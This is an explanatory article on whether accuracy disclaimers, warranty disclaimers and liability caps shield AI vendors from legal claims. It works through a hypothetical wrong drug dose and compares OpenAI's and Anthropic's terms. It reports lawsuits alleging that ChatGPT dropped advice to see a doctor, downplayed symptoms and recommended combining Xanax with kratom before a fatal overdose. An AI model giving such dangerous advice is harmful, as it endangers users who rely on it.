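# Do accuracy disclaimers shield AI vendors from product liability?

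## What is an accuracy disclaimer, and what could it do in law?

An accuracy disclaimer is a notice that an AI system's outputs may be wrong and that users should check them. It may appear next to a chatbot's answers, in the terms of use, or both. Vendors, the companies that develop AI systems and supply them to users and businesses, have good reason to post one. Chatbots such as ChatGPT generate text by predicting which words are likely to come next. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) points out that their false sentences read just like the true ones and sometimes include invented quotations from invented articles.

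If someone relies on a wrong answer and sues the vendor, whether the notice protects the vendor depends on the type of claim. Neither American nor European law has a single rule about disclaimers. Wording that defeats a claim for breach of contract may be irrelevant to a claim for physical injury. People also use "disclaimer" for at least four kinds of wording that work in different ways.

### Four kinds of notice

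The most familiar kind is a line on the screen. In 2023 ChatGPT's home page told first-time users that it might get things wrong. One of the three legal and computing scholars who wrote the article just quoted had used a paid account for months without seeing that page, and saw only a line of small type under each chat: "ChatGPT may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts." The chatbot HuggingChat put a similar notice on its sign-up page. Microsoft's *Hugging Chat*, an entry in a collection of design examples, recommends that notice as a way to reduce overreliance, a practical purpose apart from any lawsuit, but cautions that such measures can backfire and that designers should test them on real users. Vendors sometimes repeat the message in their terms. According to TechSpot, Microsoft's terms for its Copilot assistant include a warning that it "can make mistakes" and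 that people use it at their own risk.

A warranty disclaimer is a contract term, often just "as is", that denies promises about quality. It doesn't describe how often the product fails or in what way. In the United States, the main source of the warranties it removes is the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on sales and other commercial dealings that every state has adopted in large part. Fortnow and Kim explain the code's two kinds of warranty in *Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services*. An express warranty is a factual claim or promise about the product that becomes part of the bargain, and an advertisement can create one. Implied warranties arise without anyone stating them. A merchant's goods must be fit for their ordinary purpose. If the seller has reason to know that the buyer has a particular purpose and is relying on the seller's judgment, the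 goods must be fit for that purpose too.

A liability cap limits what the customer can recover if the vendor is liable. It may exclude a type of loss, such as lost profits, or set a maximum sum. OpenAI's 2023 terms, for instance, set the maximum at the greater of $100 and what the customer had paid in the previous twelve months.

The last kind is hedging in the output itself, as when a chatbot adds "ask your pharmacist" to an answer about medicines. The model itself generates this advice, and may include it in one conversation but not the next. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* describes a suit by a man who nearly died of a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. He alleges that ChatGPT first told him to see a physician, but in later conversations dropped that advice, suggested specific drugs and played down his symptoms.

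A chatbot can also give both warnings and dangerous advice. In May 2026, the parents of Sam Nelson sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026). Nelson, who was 19, had died after combining alcohol with Xanax and kratom, a herbal product with opioid-like effects. According to Gizmodo's account of the complaint, ChatGPT warned about mixing benzodiazepines, the drug class that includes Xanax. But the complaint alleges that on the same day the chatbot "actively recommended" Xanax with kratom, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026). These are allegations, but they show why it is hard to assess the effect of a hedge without considering the rest of the answer.

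### The tenfold dose

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how much of a prescription drug to take. The right dose is 5 milligrams, but the chatbot answers 50 milligrams, beneath a notice that it can make mistakes. The user takes 50 milligrams and also gives the drug to a relative with the same complaint, and both end up in hospital. A clinic that pays for the chatbot under a business contract gets the same answer, orders stock to match, and has to write off most of it, though none of its patients are hurt.

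When signing up, the user accepted the vendor's terms, which contain a warranty disclaimer and a liability cap. The clinic accepted a business version of those terms. The relative, who accepted no terms, never opened the chatbot and never saw the notice, is what the law calls a third party.

### What the words can do in a lawsuit

Such words can warn of a danger, which gives people a chance to protect themselves, in this case by checking the dose with a pharmacist. Leaving out a warning can also make a product legally defective. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, practitioners and scholars, publishes influential summaries of American law called Restatements. Under the 1998 Restatement on product liability, reproduced in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a product is defective if reasonable instructions or warnings could have reduced a foreseeable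 risk and leaving them out made the product not reasonably safe. Lawyers call this a failure to warn, and a vendor that deleted every notice would risk a claim on that basis. But the notice may not help the vendor much, because "can make mistakes" does not mention drugs, doses or the size of the possible error, and a warning on the user's screen does not protect the relative.

Disclaimers can withdraw a promise by changing the agreement between vendor and customer, whether or not they make the customer more careful. If the clinic complains that the chatbot was unfit for ordinary use, the vendor will cite the words "as is" and reply that it never promised fitness. A statement that the service is not professional advice has a similar but narrower effect. According to an objection quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, a legal malpractice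 claim needs some sort of agreement to give legal advice. Wording that sends users to a licensed professional makes such an agreement harder to show.

Accuracy disclaimers can limit damages. A cap takes effect once the claimant has otherwise won, so it doesn't affect whether the answer was wrong or the vendor was at fault. If a court enforced a $100 cap against a user with a $50,000 hospital bill, the user would win the case but still bear nearly the whole loss.

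Finally, disclaimers can change how a reasonable reader understands a statement. Some claims depend on whether the defendant stated a fact, which context decides. Henderson and colleagues imagine prompts about a man named Brian Lee. If a user asks what crimes Lee has committed and the chatbot answers "robbery", that is a factual assertion, but the same accusation is fiction if the user asked for a story about a robber named Brian Lee. An accuracy disclaimer might make an answer read somewhat less like an assertion and more like a guess. For the 50-milligram answer, the issue is whether a reasonable user who had seen the notice would still treat the figure as information to act on.

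One wording can serve more than one of these purposes, but rarely all of them. The on-screen line may warn users and affect how they read the answer, but it is poorly suited to removing implied warranties. The New York version of the Code, printed in the New York State Senate's *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties*, requires either conspicuous wording that mentions merchantability (fitness for ordinary use) or an expression like "as is" that makes plain that there is no implied warranty. An "as is" clause, however, does not warn users about dangers such as overdoses.

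A disclaimer can also count against the vendor that relies on it. Negligence law generally covers only harm that the defendant could reasonably have anticipated, and an injured user can cite the disclaimer as evidence that the vendor anticipated wrong answers. The disclaimer may also increase the user's own legal risk. Henderson and colleagues argue that a user who knows from the disclaimer that the output may be false, and still passes on an accusation from it, is more open to a defamation claim.

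### What a claimant must prove

American product cases rest mainly on negligence, strict liability and breach of warranty, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), though claimants may also allege consumer protection violations, fraud and negligent misrepresentation. They usually plead more than one claim. Nelson's parents pleaded strict liability, negligence, practising medicine without a license and a breach of California's unfair competition law, according to Mealey's *Parents Claim ChatGPT's Advice Led To 19-Year-Old's Drug Overdose, Death* (2026). Because each claim has its own elements, a disclaimer may defeat one but not the others.

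**Contract and warranty.** The claimant has to show a promise, a product that fell short of it and a resulting loss. Under the text in the New York State Senate's *Express Warranties by Affirmation, Promise, Description, Sample* (2014), a seller gives an express warranty by making a factual claim or promise about the goods that becomes part of the basis of the bargain. The seller need not use the word "guarantee" or intend to give a warranty, but mere opinion or praise does not count. The 50-milligram answer fits this rule awkwardly because it is a claim about the drug, while the vendor supplied the chatbot. An advertisement that the chatbot gives reliable medical answers would fit better. Another difficulty is that the Code's sales rules cover goods, and a chatbot on a website looks more like a service. Fortnow and Kim note, however, that courts have often applied the rules by analogy to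 dealings that were not sales of goods.

**Consumer protection.** The Federal Trade Commission, the American agency that polices deceptive business practices, set out its test for deception in a policy statement that is still the usual starting point (FTC 1983). A statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer buys or does. Nobody needs to have actually been deceived. All the states have similar statutes, and many of them let harmed consumers sue, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in Health* (2026). For the tenfold dose, such a claim would be about how the vendor sold the chatbot rather than the answer it gave, and the notice would be one part of the overall impression.

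**Negligence.** The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) lists four elements: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the claimant suffered an injury of a kind the law recognizes, and the breach caused that injury. Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach and that the link between them was direct enough, which usually means that the injury was foreseeable. The user would have to identify something careless the vendor did, such as releasing the chatbot without testing its answers on doses. The vendor could offer the notice as one of its precautions, or argue that the user's decision to ignore it was the real cause of the injury. A related claim, negligent misrepresentation, covers careless false statements that someone relied on. English law has an equivalent called negligent misstatement,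 and Counsel lists medical advice among the classic examples.

**Defamation.** FindLaw lists the elements as a false statement of fact about the claimant, communicated to someone else by a defendant who knew or should have known it was false, and damage to the claimant's reputation. Public figures in the United States must prove that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The wrong dose alone would not defame anyone, but suppose the chatbot had falsely added that a named local pharmacist lost her license for dispensing only 5 milligrams. She could then bring a claim, and she too is a third party who never accepted the terms. The notice would matter through its effect on whether the user took the accusation as fact.

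Under **strict product liability**, a claimant need not prove that the vendor was careless. The claimant must show that a commercial seller sold a product, that the product was defective when sold, and that the defect caused an injury. The defect can be a failure to warn, a manufacturing defect, where one unit departs from its intended design, or a design defect, where the design itself is flawed. Under the 1998 Restatement, a claimant who alleges a design defect points to a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced or avoided the risk. For the chatbot, that might be a version that checks every dose against a pharmaceutical reference before displaying it. An on-screen notice is a much more obvious defense to the claim that the vendor failed to warn than to the claim that it could have built a safer chatbot. All of this applies only if a chatbot is a "product", and American courts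 have historically been reluctant to treat software as one.

### Who was harmed, what was lost, and which law applies

The first question is who is suing, because contracts generally bind only those who enter into them. The vendor can raise its warranty disclaimer and liability cap against the user and the clinic, but it has no agreement with the relative. The relative does not need one to bring a strict liability claim. The older Restatement rule of 1965, which most states adopted, applies even if the injured person neither bought the product nor had a contract with the seller. The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* (2014) likewise describes product liability as covering injury to a buyer or a third party. The relative's difficulty is causation, which the vendor can dispute because another person read the answer and handed over the drug.

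What the claimant lost matters nearly as much. Bodily injury gets the most protection. The Code's *Contractual Modification or Limitation of Remedy*, as published by the New York State Senate, presumes that a term is unconscionable, and so unenforceable, if it limits consequential damages (those for further harm caused by a breach) for personal injury from consumer goods. It makes no such presumption for commercial loss. The clinic's written-off stock is also pure economic loss, meaning money lost other than through injury to a person or damage to property, and courts have generally been less willing to hear negligence claims for that. The Restatement's product liability rule likewise covers harm to persons or property. The clinic may therefore have to rely on its contract, which contains the vendor's disclaimers. Loss of reputation, like the pharmacist's, leads to a defamation claim.

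The same facts can lead to different outcomes depending on which law applies. In the United States, tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence and defamation) is mostly state law, so the rules vary by state. Product liability in Canada is a matter of negligence, as Torys' *Who is responsible when AI causes harm?* explains, so a claimant has to show fault. The European Union uses strict liability for defective products. Its new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, expressly makes software a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) describes American litigation and some new state laws as moving in the same direction. If a chatbot released after 9 December 2026 gave users in Toronto and Munich the same answer with the same disclaimer, an injured user could have to prove fault in Toronto but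 not in Munich.

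## What do the major AI vendors' terms say?

The users in Toronto and Munich would also have accepted different contracts. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since January 1, 2026, cover individuals in most of the world. Its *Europe Terms of Use* cover people in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Switzerland and the UK. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also varies its contract by region. The general version of its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) took effect on October 8, 2025.

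Businesses sign different contracts, such as Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* or the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, 2026, add rules for particular products. The table compares the four main contracts outside Europe.

| | OpenAI, consumer | Anthropic, consumer | OpenAI, business | Anthropic, business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
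| Accuracy | Output "may not always be accurate" | Outputs may contain "material inaccuracies" | No guarantee that content will be accurate | Factual claims may be "false, incomplete, misleading" |
| Duty to check | Evaluate output before using or sharing it | Confirm output independently before relying on it | Customer alone evaluates accuracy | Customer evaluates output and warns its own users |
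| Warranty | "As is" | "As is" | Service will match its documentation; otherwise "as is" | "As is" |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 6 months' fees or $100, whichever is greater | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Banned uses (examples) | Decisions with a legal or material effect on a person | Securities trading and investment advice | Breaches of law or OpenAI's policies | Breaches of law or Anthropic's policies |
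| Vendor covers claims against customer | No | No | Intellectual property only, no cap | Intellectual property only, no cap |
| Customer covers claims against vendor | Businesses only | Yes, for any use | Claims over its apps, its content or misuse | Claims over its inputs or misuse |

### What consumers agree to

OpenAI's and Anthropic's consumer contracts contain more detailed warnings about errors than the on-screen disclaimer. OpenAI attributes errors to "the probabilistic nature of machine learning" and tells users not to treat outputs as their sole source of facts or as a substitute for professional advice. Anthropic adds that outputs may be wrong even if they appear accurate "because of their level of detail or specificity". An exact figure such as 50 milligrams can appear accurate for this reason. Neither contract gives an error rate or lists the subjects on which the chatbot is least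 reliable.

A few years ago, many companies disclaimed responsibility for errors without warning users about them. *Decoding the Digital Fine Print* (Narayanan, 2024) looked at 86 generative AI companies with more than 50 employees and found terms of service for 64. All 64 disclaimed warranties and 60 limited their liability, but 51 did not mention any limitations of the tool. The sample ranged from music generators to cloud providers, so it is only a rough baseline for today's large chatbots.

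Under OpenAI's terms, users also "must evaluate Output for accuracy" before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. That is hard for someone who asked the chatbot because they didn't know the answer. In the tenfold-dose case, the user who gave the drug to a relative without checking the dose would have breached this term.

OpenAI's terms bar users from using output about a person to make decisions that could have a legal or material impact on that person, and they list medical decisions as an example. Whether the ban covers the relative may depend on what the user typed. An answer about the relative's own dose is output about a person, but an answer about the usual adult dose probably is not. Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have also barred tailored advice that requires a license, such as medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved.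 Anthropic's consumer terms bar users from relying on Claude to trade securities or to give or receive investment advice.

The liability caps are low. After a year, a subscriber who pays $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. Someone on a free plan could recover at most $100 from either. OpenAI has calculated its cap the same way since at least 2023.

The two companies draft the rest of the limit differently. OpenAI excludes indirect, consequential and similar losses, and then caps its total liability "under these terms". It doesn't mention negligence or strict liability, so an injured user has some room to argue that such claims fall outside the cap. Anthropic excludes damages of every kind, including direct ones, and names negligence and strict liability. Read literally, this leaves nothing for Anthropic's cap to limit, so the cap seems to be a fallback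 in case a court refuses to enforce the full exclusion. Anthropic says it prints this part in capitals "to make sure that you see it". The capitals also have a legal use, because American sales law requires some warranty disclaimers to be conspicuous.

Anthropic's terms also require consumers to indemnify the company, meaning they must cover its losses, including reasonable legal fees, from any claim related to their use of the service. Under this wording, if the relative sued Anthropic, the company could ask the user to pay. OpenAI requires an indemnity only from businesses and organizations.

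OpenAI's consumers outside Europe also give up most of their access to the courts. They waive class actions and agree to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge or jury, though they can still use small claims courts. They can opt out of arbitration by filling in a form within 30 days of creating an account, long before most people will have any reason to sue. If 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers bring similar complaints within 90 days, the arbitration service groups the complaints into batches of up to 50.

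### How the text changes in Europe

OpenAI's European terms repeat the accuracy clause, including the duty to check outputs, but much of the rest of the contract is different. OpenAI promises to provide the service with "reasonable skill and care" and to act with "professional diligence". Consumers can bring claims in their local courts under the law of the country where they live. The main terms have no "as is" clause and no liability cap.

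OpenAI still limits its responsibility. If it has acted with professional diligence, it is responsible for loss it causes only if the loss results from a breach of the terms or was reasonably foreseeable when the user accepted them. The user in Munich could argue that harm from a wrong answer was foreseeable, because OpenAI warned of inaccurate output in the same document.

The British version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) stays closer to the American text. It keeps the words "as is" and a liability cap, here the greater of six months' fees and £100. But Anthropic does not limit its liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence, for fraud, or for anything else where a limit would be unlawful. Paying subscribers keep their legal rights to a service that is of satisfactory quality, fit for purpose and as described. Anthropic also accepts responsibility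 for foreseeable loss caused by its negligence or breach, and the British text omits the indemnity Anthropic asks of users elsewhere. A British user hospitalised by the wrong dose could therefore claim the full loss if a court found Anthropic negligent, but Anthropic could rely on the cap if the same error had only cost the user money.

These concessions protect consumers, so a European who uses the chatbot for work may not get them. OpenAI's European terms include an addendum on business use, which restores the $100 cap and applies California law. The main terms would cover a freelance translator in Munich who asks about a holiday, but the addendum would apply when the same translator asks about a client's contract. British consumers who use Anthropic's service agree not to use it commercially, and Anthropic accepts no liability to them for lost business.

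Outside Europe, the terms use qualifying phrases to account for laws that a contract cannot override. OpenAI disclaims warranties "except to the extent prohibited by law" and limits damages only as far as the law permits. It adds that some countries and states do not allow such limits, so "some or all of the terms above may not apply to you". Anthropic's terms include nearly the same sentence. Both companies thus concede that their terms may overstate their protection, but neither tells readers which sentences have no effect where they live. A user with a $50,000 hospital bill might read the cap on damages and give up, although local law might allow a claim far above the cap.

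### Who bears responsibility for outputs

In *Terms of (Ab)Use*, Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) studied the terms of a wider group of companies from the position of an EU consumer. They covered six services: ChatGPT, Claude, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Le Chat from the French company Mistral, and the chatbot of the Chinese company DeepSeek. They archived the terms on November 6, 2025, and reviewed 21 documents. Two annotators separately answered 59 questions about each service, and an annotator with experience of legal terms then settled the differences.

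The two readers in each pair disagreed on 86 answers, about a quarter of the total, usually because one had recorded something the other had not. More than half of the disagreements concerned Copilot and DeepSeek. Only two concerned Le Chat, whose terms were in a single document. Ordinary users are unlikely to do better than these researchers, who had a checklist.

The six companies' terms on responsibility hardly differed. All made users solely responsible for ensuring that outputs complied with the company's rules, and liable, particularly to third parties, for outputs that did not. None accepted liability for outputs or gave users guidance on how to meet their responsibilities. All disclaimed warranties and offered no assurance of accuracy to either paying or free users. All could suspend or close the accounts of users who broke the rules.

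The authors object that users cannot control the outputs they are held responsible for. An output depends on the model, its training data and hidden instructions that the company adds to each request, while the user can only reword the request and hope for a better result. They point out that after people used xAI's chatbot Grok to produce child sexual abuse material, the social network X repeated that only users were responsible for outputs.

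The finding that no company accepted liability concerns the clauses on outputs, so European consumers may still have a claim under other parts of these contracts. OpenAI's promise of reasonable skill and care, for instance, might support a claim over a badly wrong answer. Pandit and colleagues also report an explicit "as is" disclaimer for every service except Gemini. For OpenAI, that description fits the rules for beta features better than the main European terms. The researchers did not examine advertising or on-screen notices, and they think warranty disclaimers are very likely widespread outside AI too.

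DeepSeek's terms were the least favorable to consumers on disputes. They applied only Chinese law, wherever the consumer lived, and required proceedings to take place in China. The paper considers this choice of law unfair under the EU's directive on consumer contracts. Of the five companies with an "as is" disclaimer, only DeepSeek did not qualify it by reference to applicable law.

Microsoft's terms attracted press attention in 2026 because they described Copilot as being for "entertainment purposes", even though people use it for work. Users may have struggled to find those terms. Pandit and colleagues tried the link from Copilot's site on several devices and browsers, but it led to a marketing page. They eventually found a document titled "Copilot Terms of Use" through a web search.

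### What business customers get

Business customers get more contractual protection than consumers do, but little of it concerns wrong answers. OpenAI warrants to them only that the service will conform "in all material respects" with its documentation. This would help the clinic in the tenfold-dose case only if the documentation had described something relevant, such as a feature that checks doses. OpenAI expressly does not guarantee accurate content, and it makes the customer solely responsible for evaluating outputs. Anthropic gives no warranty about the quality of the service and also disclaims accuracy.

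Suppose the clinic had paid $6,000 over the previous year when it wrote off $40,000 of stock. Under either contract it could recover at most $6,000. It might get nothing, because both companies exclude consequential losses and could argue that the write-off was one. OpenAI lifts its cap for gross negligence (extreme carelessness) and willful misconduct. Anthropic makes no such exception and expressly applies its limits to claims in "strict product liability". Both companies send business disputes to arbitration. For European businesses, Anthropic specifies Irish law and an arbitrator in Dublin.

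Both vendors, however, promise to defend paying business customers against claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property, and to pay the damages. The liability caps do not apply to these indemnities. If the chatbot's answer had copied a publisher's drug guide and the publisher had sued the clinic for using it, the vendor might pay the publisher's whole claim, but no more than a year's fees for the wrong dose in the same answer.

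OpenAI's indemnity covers customers who use its API or the Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare versions of ChatGPT, but does not mention ChatGPT Business. OpenAI will not pay if the customer knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe, switched off or ignored safety and citation features, changed the output, or had no right to use the input. It also excludes beta features, some trademark claims and third-party content. Anthropic's exceptions are similar, and include outputs that the customer has modified or combined with other technology.

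Customers also have some obligations to vendors, which matter most to deployers, the businesses that provide a vendor's system to their own customers or staff. If the clinic built a dosing app on OpenAI's model and an injured patient sued OpenAI, the clinic would have to cover OpenAI's losses, because customers must indemnify OpenAI for claims related to their applications. Anthropic's terms require a narrower indemnity, which covers claims related to the customer's inputs or to prohibited uses and does not mention outputs.

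Anthropic also requires deployers to pass on its accuracy disclaimer by telling their users not to rely on factual assertions without checking them independently. Law Insider's *Common use of Anthropic Clause in Contracts* lists three software contracts that repeat Anthropic's sentence almost word for word. The notice can therefore reach people who have never dealt with Anthropic, if they read the deployer's contract.

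Specialized products carry their own disclaimers. OpenAI tells users of ChatGPT for Healthcare to always verify the information and not to rely primarily or solely on the output when making decisions about a patient. In the same document, it says that none of its services is meant for diagnosing or treating illness. Its financial products are for information only, and it warns that their data may be inaccurate, delayed or outdated.

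### Losses caused by agents

AI agents carry out tasks as well as answering questions, so their errors can do more harm. An agent that misreads a dose, for example, can order the wrong amount itself. Anthropic's consumer terms extend the accuracy disclaimer to agents' actions, warning that they "may not be error free or operate as you intended", and make the user responsible for all of them.

OpenAI has more specific rules for its agents, which it calls dots. Users choose what access and authority to give a dot, must supervise it as the task and its possible consequences require, and are responsible for what it does and shares on their behalf, including its purchases. If a dot orders fifty boxes of a drug when the user asked for five, OpenAI tells the user to report the error promptly to the bank or payment provider. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises in these contracts to reimburse customers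 for an agent's mistakes.

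## Can a disclaimer remove warranties and cap damages?

Vendors draft their terms to leave customers with almost no contract claim over a wrong answer, but courts do not always enforce those terms as written. American courts usually enforce them against business customers. The Uniform Commercial Code and state statutes give American consumers some protection, and consumers in the EU and the UK get considerably more.

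### Why a factual promise is hard to disclaim

Under section 2-313 of the Code, printed by the New York State Senate, a seller can give an express warranty by making a factual claim or promise, describing the goods, or showing a sample or model. If a vendor sold "a dosing assistant that checks every answer against a drug database", that description would be a warranty. The buyer would not have to prove that it relied on those particular words. Under the Code's official comments, reproduced by the D.C. Council, a seller's factual claims are presumed to be part of the deal unless there is clear proof that they are not.

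A general disclaimer cannot cancel such a promise. Section 2-316, also printed by the New York State Senate, requires courts to read the promise and the disclaimer as consistent if they reasonably can; otherwise, the promise prevails. The comments reproduced by the D.C. Council explain that warranty law tries to establish what the seller agreed to sell, and that buyers are unlikely to pay a real price for a "pseudo-obligation". A seller that disclaims "all warranties, express or implied" must therefore still supply what it described.

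A court may be more likely to give effect to an accuracy disclaimer than to an "as is" clause, because the disclaimer can be consistent with the vendor's promise. Suppose a vendor promises that its chatbot gives the right dose 99% of the time and also posts a notice warning that the chatbot can make mistakes. Both statements can be true, so a court could enforce the 99% promise and still hold that a single wrong answer does not break it. The customer would then need evidence of the overall error rate. If the vendor had instead promised that the chatbot never gets a dose wrong, the notice would contradict the promise and the court should disregard the notice.

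Buyers often lose because of the parol evidence rule, which restricts the use of earlier or spoken statements to contradict a written contract that the parties meant to be final. OpenAI's 2023 terms, for example, had a clause calling them the "entire agreement" with the customer. Fortnow and Kim think that such a clause, combined with a no-warranty clause, may effectively exclude an express warranty. They cite a 2019 case in which a federal court in Michigan rejected a claim against a recreational vehicle dealer because the alleged promises were not in the written contract. If a salesperson tells the clinic that the chatbot is reliable on doses, the clinic should have that promise written into its contract. Consumers can rarely do this, but they may have a claim for false advertising.

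### Implied warranties are easier to remove

Merchantability is a modest standard. Under the New York State Senate's *Implied Warranty* (2014), goods must be fit for ordinary use, acceptable in the trade under their contract description, and true to any promises on the label. The user who took the wrong dose could argue that answering everyday health questions is one of a chatbot's ordinary purposes. The vendor could reply that all chatbots make mistakes, so an occasional wrong answer is normal for the trade.

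The warranty of fitness for a particular purpose depends more on the dealings between buyer and seller. The text printed by the New York State Senate requires that the seller have reason to know of the buyer's purpose and reliance, which someone who signs up on a website without speaking to anyone will struggle to show. The clinic might succeed if it had told the vendor's sales staff that it wanted a tool for ordering drugs and they had recommended the chatbot.

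The words "as is" normally remove the warranties of merchantability and fitness. If the seller uses other wording, a disclaimer of merchantability must name that warranty. A disclaimer of fitness does not have to name the warranty, but it must be in writing and conspicuous. According to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text*, these rules are meant to protect buyers from disclaimers they did not expect or bargain for.

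An on-screen notice that a chatbot "can make mistakes" does not meet these requirements. It may still help the vendor, because wording that fails as a disclaimer can be evidence that the warranty never arose. A user who has read an instruction to check every answer will find it harder to prove that they relied on the vendor's judgment.

The Code also excludes implied warranties against defects that a buyer should have found by examining the goods before the purchase. The comments published by the Hawaii State Legislature limit this rule, so a free trial might not count. If the buyer did not examine the goods, the exclusion applies only if the seller demanded an examination, and making the goods available is not enough. A simple examination also does not exclude warranties against hidden defects. For example, the clinic could test a chatbot for a week without asking the question that produces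 a tenfold error.

Buyers take a greater risk if they fail to check after the purchase. According to the comments, a court may find that a buyer's own conduct caused the injury if the buyer unreasonably failed to examine the goods before using them. The vendor could cite its instruction to check outputs as evidence that the user acted unreasonably. The user could reply that a layperson had no obvious reason to doubt the figure.

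### When a cap on damages is unconscionable

In a warranty claim, the user's $50,000 hospital bill would count as consequential damages. The Code would therefore presume that a cap on those damages was unconscionable if the chatbot counted as consumer goods. It makes no such presumption for the clinic's commercial loss. Limits on consequential damages allocate "unknown or undeterminable risks", according to the comments on section 2-719, which the Hawaii State Legislature also publishes. Two businesses can price in those risks or insure against them, but a consumer can rarely bargain over the price of a possible injury.

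The seller can try to rebut the presumption. A pacemaker manufacturer tried and failed in a Hawaii case, according to a note attached to the same comments. If the court strikes out the limit, the buyer can use the Code's normal remedies.

This protection has a large gap because, according to the comments, sellers can still disclaim the warranty itself. Without a warranty, there can be no breach and no warranty damages to cap. A vendor that validly sold its chatbot "as is" could therefore defeat the user's implied warranty claim, even if a $100 cap on the same claim would have been unconscionable. The user would have to rely on an express promise or on tort law, including strict liability.

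Business customers also sometimes argue that the only remedy their contract allows "fails of its essential purpose". If it does, the buyer gets the Code's normal remedies back. The usual example is a seller who promises only to repair a machine but never manages to fix it. Some courts then also strike out the separate ban on consequential damages. FindLaw's *Protecting Consequential Damages Waivers In Software License Agreements* criticizes that result as contrary to freedom of contract. Claiming that the remedy failed would probably not help the clinic much, because a vendor can always pay a refund or a capped sum.

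### Is a chatbot "goods"?

These rules apply directly only to sales of goods, which the Code defines as movable things. Courts have usually treated packaged software as goods. *Warranty Disclaimer in PC TuneUp’s EULA Fails* (2013) describes a customer's suit against AVG, the seller of the computer maintenance program PC TuneUp. The court held that the contract was not for services because AVG had not designed the program to the customer's specifications. The disclaimer in AVG's license did not defeat the warranty claim.

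Cloud software is harder to classify. The closest precedent for the clinic is *Marquette University v. Kuali, Inc.*, which the US District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin decided in February 2022. As a trial court decision, it does not bind other courts. Marquette paid more than $37,000 a year for online software for submitting grant applications. A bug counted some entries twice, which pushed a 2019 application over the $3.75 million maximum, and the funding agency rejected it. Marquette sued for nearly $4.5 million. Its contract limited the remedies for breach of warranty to termination and a refund of prepaid fees, and excluded lost revenue and consequential damages.

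Marquette tried to get around those limits by arguing that the Code applied and that the refund remedy had failed of its essential purpose. The court asked whether Marquette had mainly bought goods or services. It accepted that the software was goods, but Kuali offered it essentially free to customers who could run it themselves, so the court concluded that Marquette was paying mainly for hosting and maintenance. Because those are services, the Code did not apply and the contract's limits stood.

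Marquette's negligence claim also failed, because the exclusion covered any action "in contract or tort". Classifying the software as goods would not have saved that claim, because under Wisconsin's economic loss doctrine a buyer of goods generally cannot sue in negligence for a purely financial loss and has to rely on the contract.

A court that followed this reasoning would probably treat an online chatbot as a service, since the customer gets access for a limited time and the vendor hands nothing over. But one of the court's main reasons applies less well to ChatGPT and Claude, because customers cannot download the main models behind them for free and so are paying for the software as well as the hosting. A company that charges for hosting a freely available model is in much the same position as Kuali.

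The sale of a device with a built-in chatbot can be a mixed transaction, combining goods with an online service. Elvy (2023), in *Commercial Law as a Source of Privacy and Cybersecurity Protection*, explains how amendments to the Code proposed in 2022 treat mixed transactions in states that adopt them. The sales rules apply to the transaction if the goods predominate, and otherwise the rules about the goods themselves still cover the goods. A smart speaker's hardware would therefore carry an implied warranty, but a wrong answer from its online service might not be covered. In litigation over VTech's internet-connected toys, a federal court rejected a merchantability claim because the alleged defect was in the online service.

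Elvy also warns that companies can avoid the sales rules by putting the service in a separate agreement. Under Elvy's alternative, these rules would cover any software and services a device needs to work fully.

If a chatbot is a service, a state's general contract law applies. A service provider usually owes reasonable care but does not guarantee the result, so there may be no implied warranty of quality for an "as is" clause to remove. But Elvy cites a Texas decision that recognized an implied warranty for repairs and modifications to tangible property. Courts can also apply the Code by analogy, and one court quoted by Fortnow and Kim refused to decide the matter by the "tyranny of labels" such as "sale" and "buyer."

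The American Law Institute's Principles of the Law of Software Contracts, which are not binding, include a warranty against hidden material defects that the supplier knew about. The supplier cannot disclaim this warranty. An accuracy disclaimer might help a vendor argue that a defect was not hidden, but a warning that the product "can make mistakes" would hardly reveal a known tendency to misplace the decimal point in drug doses.

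### Federal and state consumer rules

Under the federal Magnuson-Moss Warranty Act, a company that gives consumers a written warranty on a product cannot disclaim the implied warranties, although it may be able to limit how long they last. The Act covers tangible products and does not require a written warranty, so it gives little protection to someone who subscribes to an online chatbot.

The Act could matter more for a device such as Amazon's Echo speaker, which runs the voice assistant Alexa. Fortnow and Kim found that Amazon's 2023 device terms disclaimed all warranties but added that a device might come with a limited warranty. If a speaker came with one, the general disclaimer could not remove the speaker's implied warranties.

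California's Song-Beverly Act limits "as is" sales of consumer goods. Fortnow and Kim quote its requirement that the seller attach a conspicuous notice to the goods, written in simple language. Before the sale, it must tell the buyer that:

- the goods are sold as is or with all faults
- the buyer takes the entire risk as to their quality and performance
- the buyer will pay for all necessary servicing or repair if they prove defective

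A robot maker could attach such a notice to the box, but an online chatbot has no box, so the rule does not suit it. A court may also find that the Act does not cover chatbots.

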